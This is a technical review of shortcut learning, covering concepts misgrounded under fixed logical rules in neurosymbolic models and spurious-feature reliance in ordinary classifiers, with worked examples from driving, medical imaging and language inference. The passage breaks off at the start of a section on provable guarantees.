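# Shortcut learning in neurosymbolic models: right answers from wrong concepts and wrong rules

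## How a neurosymbolic model reaches a decision, and where a shortcut can enter

Neurosymbolic models are machine-learning systems that combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into a short list of named properties, and the rules turn those properties into a decision. Neural networks handle images well, but it is hard to check what their decisions are based on, and their outputs are not guaranteed to respect a law or a safety limit. Rules are easy to read and enforce, but they work on symbols, so they need the network to convert an image's pixels first.

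Shortcut learning occurs throughout machine learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but isn't the rule the designers intended. A neurosymbolic model can obey correct logical rules, give correct answers, and still attach the wrong meanings to the words in the rules. For example, a network whose outputs have to pass through the traffic laws may still not learn what a pedestrian is. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes roughly the opposite expectation, that correct rules leave little room for shortcuts, as the consensus in the field, and argues that it is mistaken.

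### From pixels to "stop"

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, gives the example of a car with a dashboard camera that has to choose between "stop" and "go". The example simplifies a real collection of driving images. The model has two parts. The perception network ("concept extractor" in the literature) takes in the pixels and returns a probability for each of three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. A concept is a named, human-readable property of the input. The rule layer ("inference layer" in the literature) holds a single rule: the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise.

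Suppose that for one image the network returns 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The rule does not include "green light", so only the four combinations of the other two concepts matter. The network treats the concepts as independent, so the probability of each combination is the product of two probabilities, one for each concept.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision under the rule |
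|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three "stop" rows add up to 0.92, so the car stops. In general form the calculation is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c; rules) · p(c | x)

where x is the input, y is the label (the final answer, "stop" or "go"), and c runs over all concept vectors, meaning all complete assignments of values to the concepts. The factor p(c | x) comes from the network. The factor p(y | c; rules) comes from the rule layer, and in this example it is 1 when the rule gives y for that combination and 0 when it does not. A label that contradicts every combination therefore gets probability zero. The price is the length of the sum. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2^k combinations, and practical systems avoid writing them all out by first compiling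 the rules into a more compact circuit.

### Learning concepts from answers

The training set for such a model usually contains only images and labels. Labels are easy to collect from a record of what a human driver did, while marking every pedestrian and traffic light by hand takes a lot of work. The concepts are thus latent variables, meaning that the model uses them but no training example gives their correct values.

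The model can still be trained because the formula contains only sums and products of the network's outputs, so it has a derivative with respect to each output. Training usually maximizes the average of log p(y | x) over the training examples. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each concept probability would change that average, then carries the result back through the network to its weights.

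In the dashcam example, let r be the network's probability of a red light and q its probability of a pedestrian. The probability of "stop" is r + q − rq, so it rises at a rate of 1 − q = 0.8 as r increases and at a rate of 1 − r = 0.1 as q increases. If the correct label is "stop", a training step pushes both probabilities up, and pushes "red light" eight times as hard as "pedestrian", whatever the picture actually shows. Even if the frame contains a pedestrian and no traffic light, the step strengthens the network's mistaken prediction of a red light. A "go" label carries more information, because only one row of the table leads to "go", and the step then pushes both probabilities down.

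*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) explains this way of training with a game of the same form. A player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network must learn to recognise heads in pictures of coins, and its only feedback is whether the player won. If the probability of heads is 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the probability of a red ball is 0.5, the probability of winning is 0.96. The gradient of that probability is 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second and 0.08 for the ball, so the training signal is again strongest for the most confident reading.

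A model can learn concepts from answers alone. In their main demonstration, Manhaeve and colleagues took pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled each pair only with its sum. Their model learned the task faster and more accurately than a plain neural network did, and after a small change to the program it could also add numbers of several digits. However, correct answers do not guarantee that a model has learned the right concepts.

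### Four families of models

The overview by Marconato and colleagues focuses on four ways of applying rules to a network, because most research on shortcuts has used them.

DeepProbLog, the system behind the coin game, is a programming language that adds probabilities and neural networks to Prolog, a classic logic language. It computes the sum given above both in training and in use, so it always applies the rules to the concepts to get the answer.

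Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned the rules into a penalty. The Semantic Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. Training adds it, with a chosen weight, to the ordinary loss. For the dashcam image with the label "stop", it would be −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. After training, the network produces the label directly, without the rules.

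Logic Tensor Networks, set out in full by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), treat truth as a degree between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible across the data. To make a prediction, the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules given those concepts.

Abductive learning reasons from the known answer back to the concepts that could explain it. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, modelled it on the decipherment of Mayan numerals, in which a scholar guessed the meaning of a glyph and revised the guess when the arithmetic failed. When the network's symbols contradict the rules, the logic program, which need not be differentiable, finds a revision that removes the contradiction. The network then trains on the revised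 symbols as if they were correct annotations.

The weakness of this last method is that several explanations can fit the same label. In the driving example, three of the four rows in the table explain a "stop" label, but at most one of them describes the frame. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) notes more generally that all the other compatible candidates may introduce false annotations that mislead the network. And if the network outputs "red light" for a frame that contains only a pedestrian, the symbols already agree with the label, so the logic program does not revise them. Current work, such as *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026), studies which of several compatible explanations training drifts towards.

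The methods that do need derivatives have to replace "and" and "or", which jump between true and false, with smooth arithmetic. Badreddine and colleagues recommend a version built on multiplication:

- not a becomes 1 − a
- a and b becomes ab
- a or b becomes a + b − ab
- if a then b becomes 1 − a + ab

For truth values of 0.9 and 0.2, "or" gives 0.92, the same figure as the table. Fuzzy and probabilistic logic do not always agree, because rewording a rule without changing its meaning can change its fuzzy truth value but not its probability. For example, "red light or red light" means the same as "red light", but the fuzzy formula turns 0.9 into 0.99.

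Other formulas distribute the corrections differently. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, compare three versions of "and". Under multiplication, the gradient fades as any input approaches zero. The Gödel version takes the smaller of the two values, and only that input receives a correction. The Łukasiewicz version, max(0, a + b − 1), keeps a usable gradient only while a + b is greater than 1. The choice of version affects which concepts a model learns, but all of them agree with ordinary logic at exactly 0 and 1, so a network that outputs the wrong concept with full confidence gets the same answer from each.

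### Wrong concepts with no wrong answers

Two perception networks could feed their outputs to the same rule. One detects pedestrians and red lights correctly. The other outputs "red light" whenever the frame contains a pedestrian or a red light, and never outputs "pedestrian".

| In the frame | Output of the correct network | Output of the faulty network | Decision in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
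| neither | neither | neither | go |
| red light only | red light | red light | stop |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| both | both | red light | stop |

The last column is right in every row, so label accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct, is 100% for both models. If the four kinds of frame are equally common, the faulty network's concept accuracy, the share of intermediate concepts that are correct, is only 62.5%, because it gets "red light" right in three cases out of four and "pedestrian" right in two out of four. A network that swaps the two concepts has 50% concept accuracy and still has 100% label accuracy.

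More data of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every possible combination of the two concepts. Marconato and colleagues, who introduced the example in 2023, also observed that the faulty model can fit even an exhaustive training set perfectly. The labels contain no errors, and the rule is correct and complete. The model can still learn the wrong concepts because the rule gives the same label to several different concept vectors and the network is flexible enough to learn a wrong assignment among them. The two models do equally well on the training objective, so which one training produces depends on factors such as the starting weights and the design of the network.

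The fault here is in the grounding, the link between a symbol in the rules and the thing in the input that it is meant to stand for. (How symbols get their meaning is an old philosophical question, the symbol grounding problem.) A programmer who writes "pedestrian" in a rule naturally assumes that the symbol means pedestrian, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means whatever its author says it means. In a neurosymbolic model, the symbol gets its meaning from training, and its name only identifies one of the network's outputs. Measuring concept accuracy would reveal the mismatch, but that requires images with hand-marked concepts, and training on labels was supposed to avoid the expense of marking them.

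### Four failures with similar names

Confusing pedestrians with red lights is one of several ways a neurosymbolic model can go wrong while appearing to work. Papers use the word "shortcut" for faults that have different causes and need different remedies, and four of these faults are worth distinguishing.

The most familiar shortcut lies entirely within the perception network. The network relies on a spurious feature, which is something in the input that correlates with the label in the training data but has no part in the intended task. Suppose that every red light in the training frames hangs above a queue of braking cars, and the network has learned to output "red light" when it detects brake lights. Its concept accuracy on such frames would be excellent, but the model would drive through a red light on an empty road. Adding frames like that to the training data would correct the error.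 Annotating the concept directly may not prevent it, because a network trained on hand-labeled red lights can still learn to rely on brake lights.

A *reasoning shortcut*, the fault in the table above, is a wrong grounding of concepts that still gives right labels under fixed, correct rules. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues defined it as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but differs from the true distribution. They deliberately excluded mistakes that better optimisation or more examples would remove. Unlike the brake-light network, a model with a reasoning shortcut has wrong concepts on the training data itself. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives an example from arithmetic. The training set has two pairs of digit images: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the sum 5. A network that reads the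 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 2 as a 4 and the 3 as a 1 gets both sums right.

In both of those cases, somebody has written the rules in advance. Some models learn the rules as well, and then the concepts and rules can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *joint reasoning shortcut*. In its example, a model has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even with even, odd with odd, and odd followed by even. The model can learn to represent each digit as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, and to subtract the second value from the first. The results for the training pairs are 0, 0 and 1, all correct, but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is wrong. If the correct rule were fixed in advance, reducing each digit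 to 1 or 0 would still be a reasoning shortcut, but the model would give the right parity for every pair, including even followed by odd.

When a model learns both its concepts and its rules, correctness is harder to define because the learned concepts have no names. Bortolotti and colleagues count a solution as correct if each learned concept matches exactly one true concept, up to reordering and one-to-one renaming, and the learned rules undo that renaming before applying the right logic. For example, a model can store "no pedestrian" where a person would store "pedestrian", as long as its rules undo the negation. A model that fits the training data perfectly but fails this test has a joint reasoning shortcut, even if its concepts are all correct and its only fault is an oversimplified rule.

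In *vacuous satisfaction*, a model satisfies a rule of the form "if A then B" by never asserting A. Such a rule is true whenever A is false, so the model can satisfy it without learning anything about B. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, illustrate this with a digit classifier that gets no labels for the digit 6. Instead, it gets a rule that if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, then the image is a 6. They report that existing methods tend to satisfy the rule by suppressing the answer "9" for all rotated images, including those of real sixes.

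The multiplication formula shows why training moves in that direction. Let a be the degree to which the rotated image counts as a 9, and b the degree to which the upright image counts as a 6. The rule's truth value is 1 − a + ab. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 early in training, for example, the value is 0.73. Lowering a increases this value at a rate of 0.9, while raising b increases it at a rate of only 0.3. Training therefore mainly lowers a, and as a shrinks, so does the effect of raising b. When a reaches zero, the rule's truth value is 1 and the network receives no further signal about sixes.

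Takemura and Inoue call this fault a constraint satisfaction shortcut, and they separate it from wrong concept mappings, which they call cognition shortcuts. A classifier that never learned the digit 6 makes visible errors when tested on labelled sixes, whereas a reasoning shortcut cannot be detected from the answers to its own task. The exact wording of a rule also matters. "Stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light" requires at least one of those concepts to be present in every "stop" frame, but a network can always satisfy "If there is a pedestrian, stop" by never outputting "pedestrian".

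### Which benefits need correct concepts

The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists four reasons for wanting a neurosymbolic model: it performs well on complex inputs, its outputs comply with the rules, its concepts can be reused in new tasks, and people can follow its reasoning. Reasoning shortcuts do not affect the first two. The faulty network in the table stops exactly when it should, and its decisions obey the rule. The overview concludes that reasoning shortcuts are not a problem for an application that needs only these two benefits.

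That conclusion is right, but "comply" has a narrow meaning here. DeepProbLog and abductive learning guarantee that the answer is consistent with the concepts the network has produced, but not that those concepts match what is on the street. If the network misses a pedestrian and outputs "no red light, no pedestrian", then "go" is a valid answer. The Semantic Loss guarantees even less, because the rules are absent after training. Its outputs are certain to comply only if the penalty has fallen to exactly zero, and even then they may not comply on new images. Logic Tensor Networks fall somewhere in between.

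Manhaeve and colleagues wrote of their digit recogniser that "the learned network can then be reused for arbitrary tasks involving digits". Such reuse is a large part of the appeal, because one good pedestrian detector could work with any number of rule sets, but it depends completely on the network's concepts being correctly grounded. The recogniser that reads a 2 as a 4 and a 3 as a 1 adds that pair correctly but gives their product as 4 instead of 6. Similarly, if an ambulance's rules allow it to pass red lights in an emergency and its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the rules would allow it to drive on when a pedestrian is in its path.

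Readable explanations depend just as much on grounding, and a grounding failure is harder to notice in them. If the faulty model stopped in front of a pedestrian, its explanation would be that the light was red. The decision is correct, and so is the rule that a red light means stop. But the premise is false, and a reader who has the explanation but not the image cannot tell.

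## Shortcuts in ordinary neural networks: field observations and laboratory tests

Shortcuts first became a recognised problem in models that have no rule layer. Ordinary classifiers map an image or a sentence directly to an answer, and people usually judge them by their accuracy on held-out examples from the same collection as the training data. The best-known shortcuts appeared in models that scored well on this measure.

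### A horse detector that relied on a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The network's average precision on horses was 81.6%, close to the older model's 80.5%.

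The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which parts of a picture each model relied on. This method passes the model's final score backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares add up to the score and are shown as a heat map. The network's heat map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. When the researchers edited the tag out, the classifier no longer detected the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse.

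So the model that relied on the tag was not a neural network, although the case is a standard example in the literature on deep learning. The neural network had learned a different shortcut, from the way its images were padded. It accepted only square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to treat the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the pictures differently. Inspecting heat maps by hand for all 20 kinds of object had not revealed this. The researchers found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps of a whole dataset into clusters, so that a person can check a few typical strategies instead of thousands of pictures.

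Clever Hans, a horse that caused a sensation around 1900, supposedly could count but was responding to cues unrelated to the arithmetic. The name fits because the tag worked in the official test too. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, and neither the organisers nor the participants noticed the tags for many years. The training and test pictures came from the same crawl, so relying on the tag did not lower a classifier's test score.

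### X-rays that gave away the hospital

A medical case shows the same fault, with higher stakes and a better experiment. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

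They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture than on either part because many pairs of X-rays with and without pneumonia in the mixture come from different hospitals. In the full data, 91% of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia come from NIH. A model that used only the hospital would rank 73% of random pairs correctly and 2% wrongly, and the remaining 25% would be ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86 without using the lungs.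 Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on their test set. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so the researchers varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia directly. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well on data from Indiana as on data from the two training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network's score rose on data from the training hospitals but not on data from Indiana.

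That is strong evidence for the shortcut, but the shortcut doesn't explain every gap between hospitals. The Indiana set contains only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true value behind the 0.815 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained only on NIH data or only on Mount Sinai data also lost accuracy at the other hospital, and a difference in rates within the training data can't explain that loss.

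### Counting shared words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. When the sentences share most of their words, the first often implies the second, so a classifier can score well by measuring word overlap. This shortcut fails on pairs like "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test set designed to expose such heuristics. Negation is another shortcut. In MNLI, a large training set for the task, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears.

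A pattern in the data can correlate with a label without a model relying on it, so *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for correlation and reliance separately. A language model first proposes surface patterns and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then discard patterns with no reliable link to a label. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

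For BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, the procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. For its successor RoBERTa, it confirmed six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the contradiction cues that BERT used, although both had trained on the same sentences. The procedure confirmed no patterns on film reviews and other sentiment data. A list of correlations would have wrongly suggested shortcuts in the sentiment data and missed the difference between the two models.

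### What makes a rule a shortcut

Robert Geirhos and colleagues reviewed such cases in 2020. According to the summary in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), they define a shortcut by its failure on data from a different distribution than the training set. This definition depends on distinguishing three kinds of performance that a single accuracy figure combines. An idealised version of the pneumonia case shows how they differ.

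| What the network has learned | Training images | New images from the same hospitals | Images from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| each training image by heart | right | chance | chance |
| which hospital took the image | mostly right | mostly right | chance |
| the signs of pneumonia | right | right | right |

An ordinary test set reveals overfitting (first row), but only an out-of-distribution test (last column) distinguishes the second row from the third. The dashcam network that confuses pedestrians with red lights would pass even that test, as long as the task is only to stop or go.

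Li, Gai and Zhang mention two other definitions of a shortcut in use. The first is a feature whose link to the label isn't causal, and the second is a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. The three definitions often pick out the same features, but a causal feature can be easy to disrupt, and a non-causal one can still predict the label in every hospital tested.

### Why training takes the easy feature

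If both the hospital and the lungs predict the label, the training objective does not require a network to use the hospital. The usual explanation for why networks use it anyway is *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that when several features predict the label, networks tend to use the one that is easiest to fit and neglect the others. Their finding describes this tendency but does not explain how it arises. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved how it arises in one small network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

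Each example in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This XOR function is the real pattern, or signal. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is less than ½, so a smaller λ means a stronger correlation. The remaining numbers are coin flips.

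| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Usual value of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

x₁ and x₂ predict the label only in combination, whereas x₃ predicts it alone, and a straight line separates the two values of x₃.

The network has two layers:

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

p is the number of neurons, wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j, and aⱼ is its output weight. The sign of f(x) is the network's answer. Such a network needs only four neurons to represent the right solution, because the function ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|) always equals the label and each absolute value takes two neurons. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts both layers after each batch of fresh examples.

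At the start, all the weights are tiny, so f(x) is close to zero and every example pushes on the weights equally hard. The pushes on a neuron's weight for x₃ mostly point in the same direction, and that weight grows at a rate proportional to ½ − λ. An example moves the weights for x₁ and x₂ towards XOR only if the neuron's other inputs nearly cancel, so that x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active. In a network with d inputs of similar weight, that holds for roughly 1/√d of the examples. Both features then grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a head start of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

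LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases. In the first phase, which is very short, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially until it is much larger than the other weights, and the network's answer is x₃ for almost every input.

In the long final phase, the spurious feature x₃, which the network had been learning faster than the signal, begins to suppress the signal. The logistic loss, the standard training objective for two-way classification, gives each example less influence the more confidently the network gets it right. On a scale from 0 to 1, an example's influence is 0.5 at f(x) = 0 and falls to 0.05 once the network is right by a margin of 3. The majority examples, in which x₃ agrees with the label, could also have taught the network XOR, but they lose almost all their influence because x₃ already gives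 the right answer for them. The minority examples keep their full influence, but there are very few of them, and the weights on x₃ are now so large that x₁ and x₂ hardly ever determine whether a neuron is active.

The theorem covers correlations so strong that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows. With high probability, accuracy then tends to 100% on the majority examples and to 0% on the minority. Minority accuracy is worse than guessing because the network follows x₃, which is wrong on those examples. The network fails with about as much data as it would need to learn XOR if x₃ were absent, so the shortcut prevents it from learning XOR, in addition to being learned first.

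For weaker correlations there are simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron, but no full proof. When x₃ is wrong in enough examples, the errors on those examples eventually outweigh the gain from relying on x₃, the weight on x₃ falls back, and some neurons learn XOR. In the one-neuron analysis, the signal then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 when x₃ is wrong in 10% of examples, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in the counterexamples slows the growth about four- to sevenfold. After the network learns XOR, it still keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

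Li, Gai and Zhang are more hopeful about small batches. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Noise in the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while smaller batches weakened it. In their theory, gradient descent favours the shortcut when run on the whole dataset and the real feature when run on small batches. LaBonte and Muthukumar also train in batches, but their network keeps relying on the shortcut. The two results do not conflict outright, because Li, Gai and Zhang assume that separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the real feature have already formed. In the XOR simulations, such subnetworks appear only when the correlation is weak enough. Small batches may help shift a network's reliance from one learned feature to another, but these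 results do not prove that they help it learn the second feature.

### Where in the network the damage sits

A shortcut in a real image network might be in just one of its many layers, where a repair could target it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tried to locate shortcuts using three image tasks, each with a clean and a skewed version. In the first task, the skewed images were everyday photographs with a small handwritten digit in the corner that matched the label. The second task paired birds with backgrounds, and the third paired hair colour with gender. They divided four kinds of network into six blocks of layers each, and trained some blocks on clean images and others on skewed ones, side by side and with the same settings. They measured every network's errors on clean test images.

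This gives two measurements. If the early blocks learn from clean images and the later ones from skewed images, the errors that disappear measure how much the early blocks had been *encoding* the spurious feature. In the reverse arrangement, the extra errors that remain measure how much the early blocks had been *forgetting* the real features. When ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained on skewed images with a highly visible digit that almost always matched the label, its error rate rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. The six blocks contributed to that increase as follows.

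| Block | Encoding, digit task | Forgetting, digit task | Encoding, hair-colour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the image) | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.9% | −3.2% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 19.3% | 64.5% |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.1% | 76.1% | 6.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the real ones. This order holds up well, but the encoding layers are shallow only relative to the forgetting layers. The networks encode the digit mainly in the middle blocks and gender, a more abstract feature, mainly in the fifth of six blocks. No single block accounts for the whole effect in any of the networks.

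The forgetting column is more useful for repairs. Training only the final layer on clean images, after the five blocks below it had learned from skewed ones, removed about three quarters of the extra errors. Most of the information about the real object had survived in the network, but the final layer had given it too little weight. This result is milder than the XOR theorem's, but these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they had good features before they saw the skewed images, whereas the XOR network started from nothing.

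### Averages that conceal a failing group

A standard accuracy figure can hide a shortcut, because the examples on which the shortcut fails are rare in the test set too. Waterbirds, one of the most common test beds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* that 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background. Suppose a classifier that relies on the background gets the following results on 1,000 pictures, 500 of each kind of bird, with the same proportion of matching backgrounds.

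| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| land bird on land | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| land bird on water | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| water bird on water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| water bird on land | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| all pictures | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

Overall accuracy is 96%. *Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the four group accuracies, is 20%. Average group accuracy, which counts each group equally whatever its size, is 69.5%.

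When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy dropped substantially. Different ways of choosing a tenth of the data also led to similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Across ten datasets, training on a subset with a weaker spurious correlation did not reliably produce a more robust classifier.

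A large drawback of worst-group accuracy is that somebody has to know what the shortcut is and label the pictures for it. In the horse case, nobody would have thought to divide the pictures by copyright tag.

### How well corrections work

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods for repairing a network that already has a shortcut, under deliberately hard conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which are used to choose settings. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, leaving eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The images included synthetic squares, faces, and two kinds of medical picture.

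The uncorrected networks scored very well on validation images, the usual measure. On tissue slides, where the shortcut was the hospital's colour cast, one network scored 99.0% on validation images but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size, and 9.2% on its worst group.

The methods intervene at different points:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
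- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high losses.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that flip the network's answer. A teacher then picks out those in which the right answer has not really changed, and the network trains on them with the correct label.

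The next table averages the published results over all nine test settings. The first four methods received the true group labels.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, but there are reasons to discount its lead somewhat. Bender also led the 2023 work that introduced CFKD. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert, and none of the other methods had such help. On one version of the tissue slides, CFKD brought no gain on average, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

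DFR's place in the table probably understates how well it works. It normally uses held-out data, but here it had to reuse 32 of the original training images in most settings. The networks had often memorised those images already, which left almost no error to learn from. On a set of follicle images with 93 examples per group, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD. The method also assumes that the network has learned the real feature and merely underweights it. The experiments of Tsoy and Konstantinov support that assumption for pretrained networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that it can fail when the correlation is nearly perfect and the network is trained from scratch, in which case retraining the final layer cannot recover the real feature.

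Without true group labels, the results were generally worse. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy, the clustering method that had exposed the aeroplane borders. It worked well when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. In four of the nine settings it gave no usable labels, and in one minority group only 20% of its labels were right. Choosing settings by accuracy on two validation images per minority group was also close to random. Even the best method misclassified more than a third of the worst group on average, so none of these corrections solves the problem when data are scarce.

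Group labels are easier to get for text, because code can check a sentence for a pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava used their confirmed patterns as groups for DFR and raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points. In detecting toxic language in online comments, DFR with their automatic groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy it reaches with hand-made demographic labels.

BERT and RoBERTa are small and old compared with the language models of 2026, and the evidence on newer systems is less direct. Li, Gai and Zhang write that scaling up has not solved the problem, and cite 2024 work on large language models that exploit quirks of particular datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, and found surface patterns that correlate with the preferred answer. They did not test whether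 any reward model relies on those patterns, and their sentiment results show that a model does not necessarily use a correlation present in the data.

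## What can be proved when the rules are fixed

Reasoning shortcuts are easier to study mathematically than shortcuts in ordinary networks because the rules are written down. Given the rules and the combinations of concepts in the training data, one can work out which wrong concepts would still give every label correctly, and sometimes prove that there are none. In ordinary networks, nobody can list in advance everything that might correlate with a label, so shortcuts are usually found only after training.

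### Sixty ways to read two sums

A network that reads each image separately can misread the digits in many ways and still fit both labels in the two training sums from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. For example, it can read the sums as 3 + 6 and 1 + 4.

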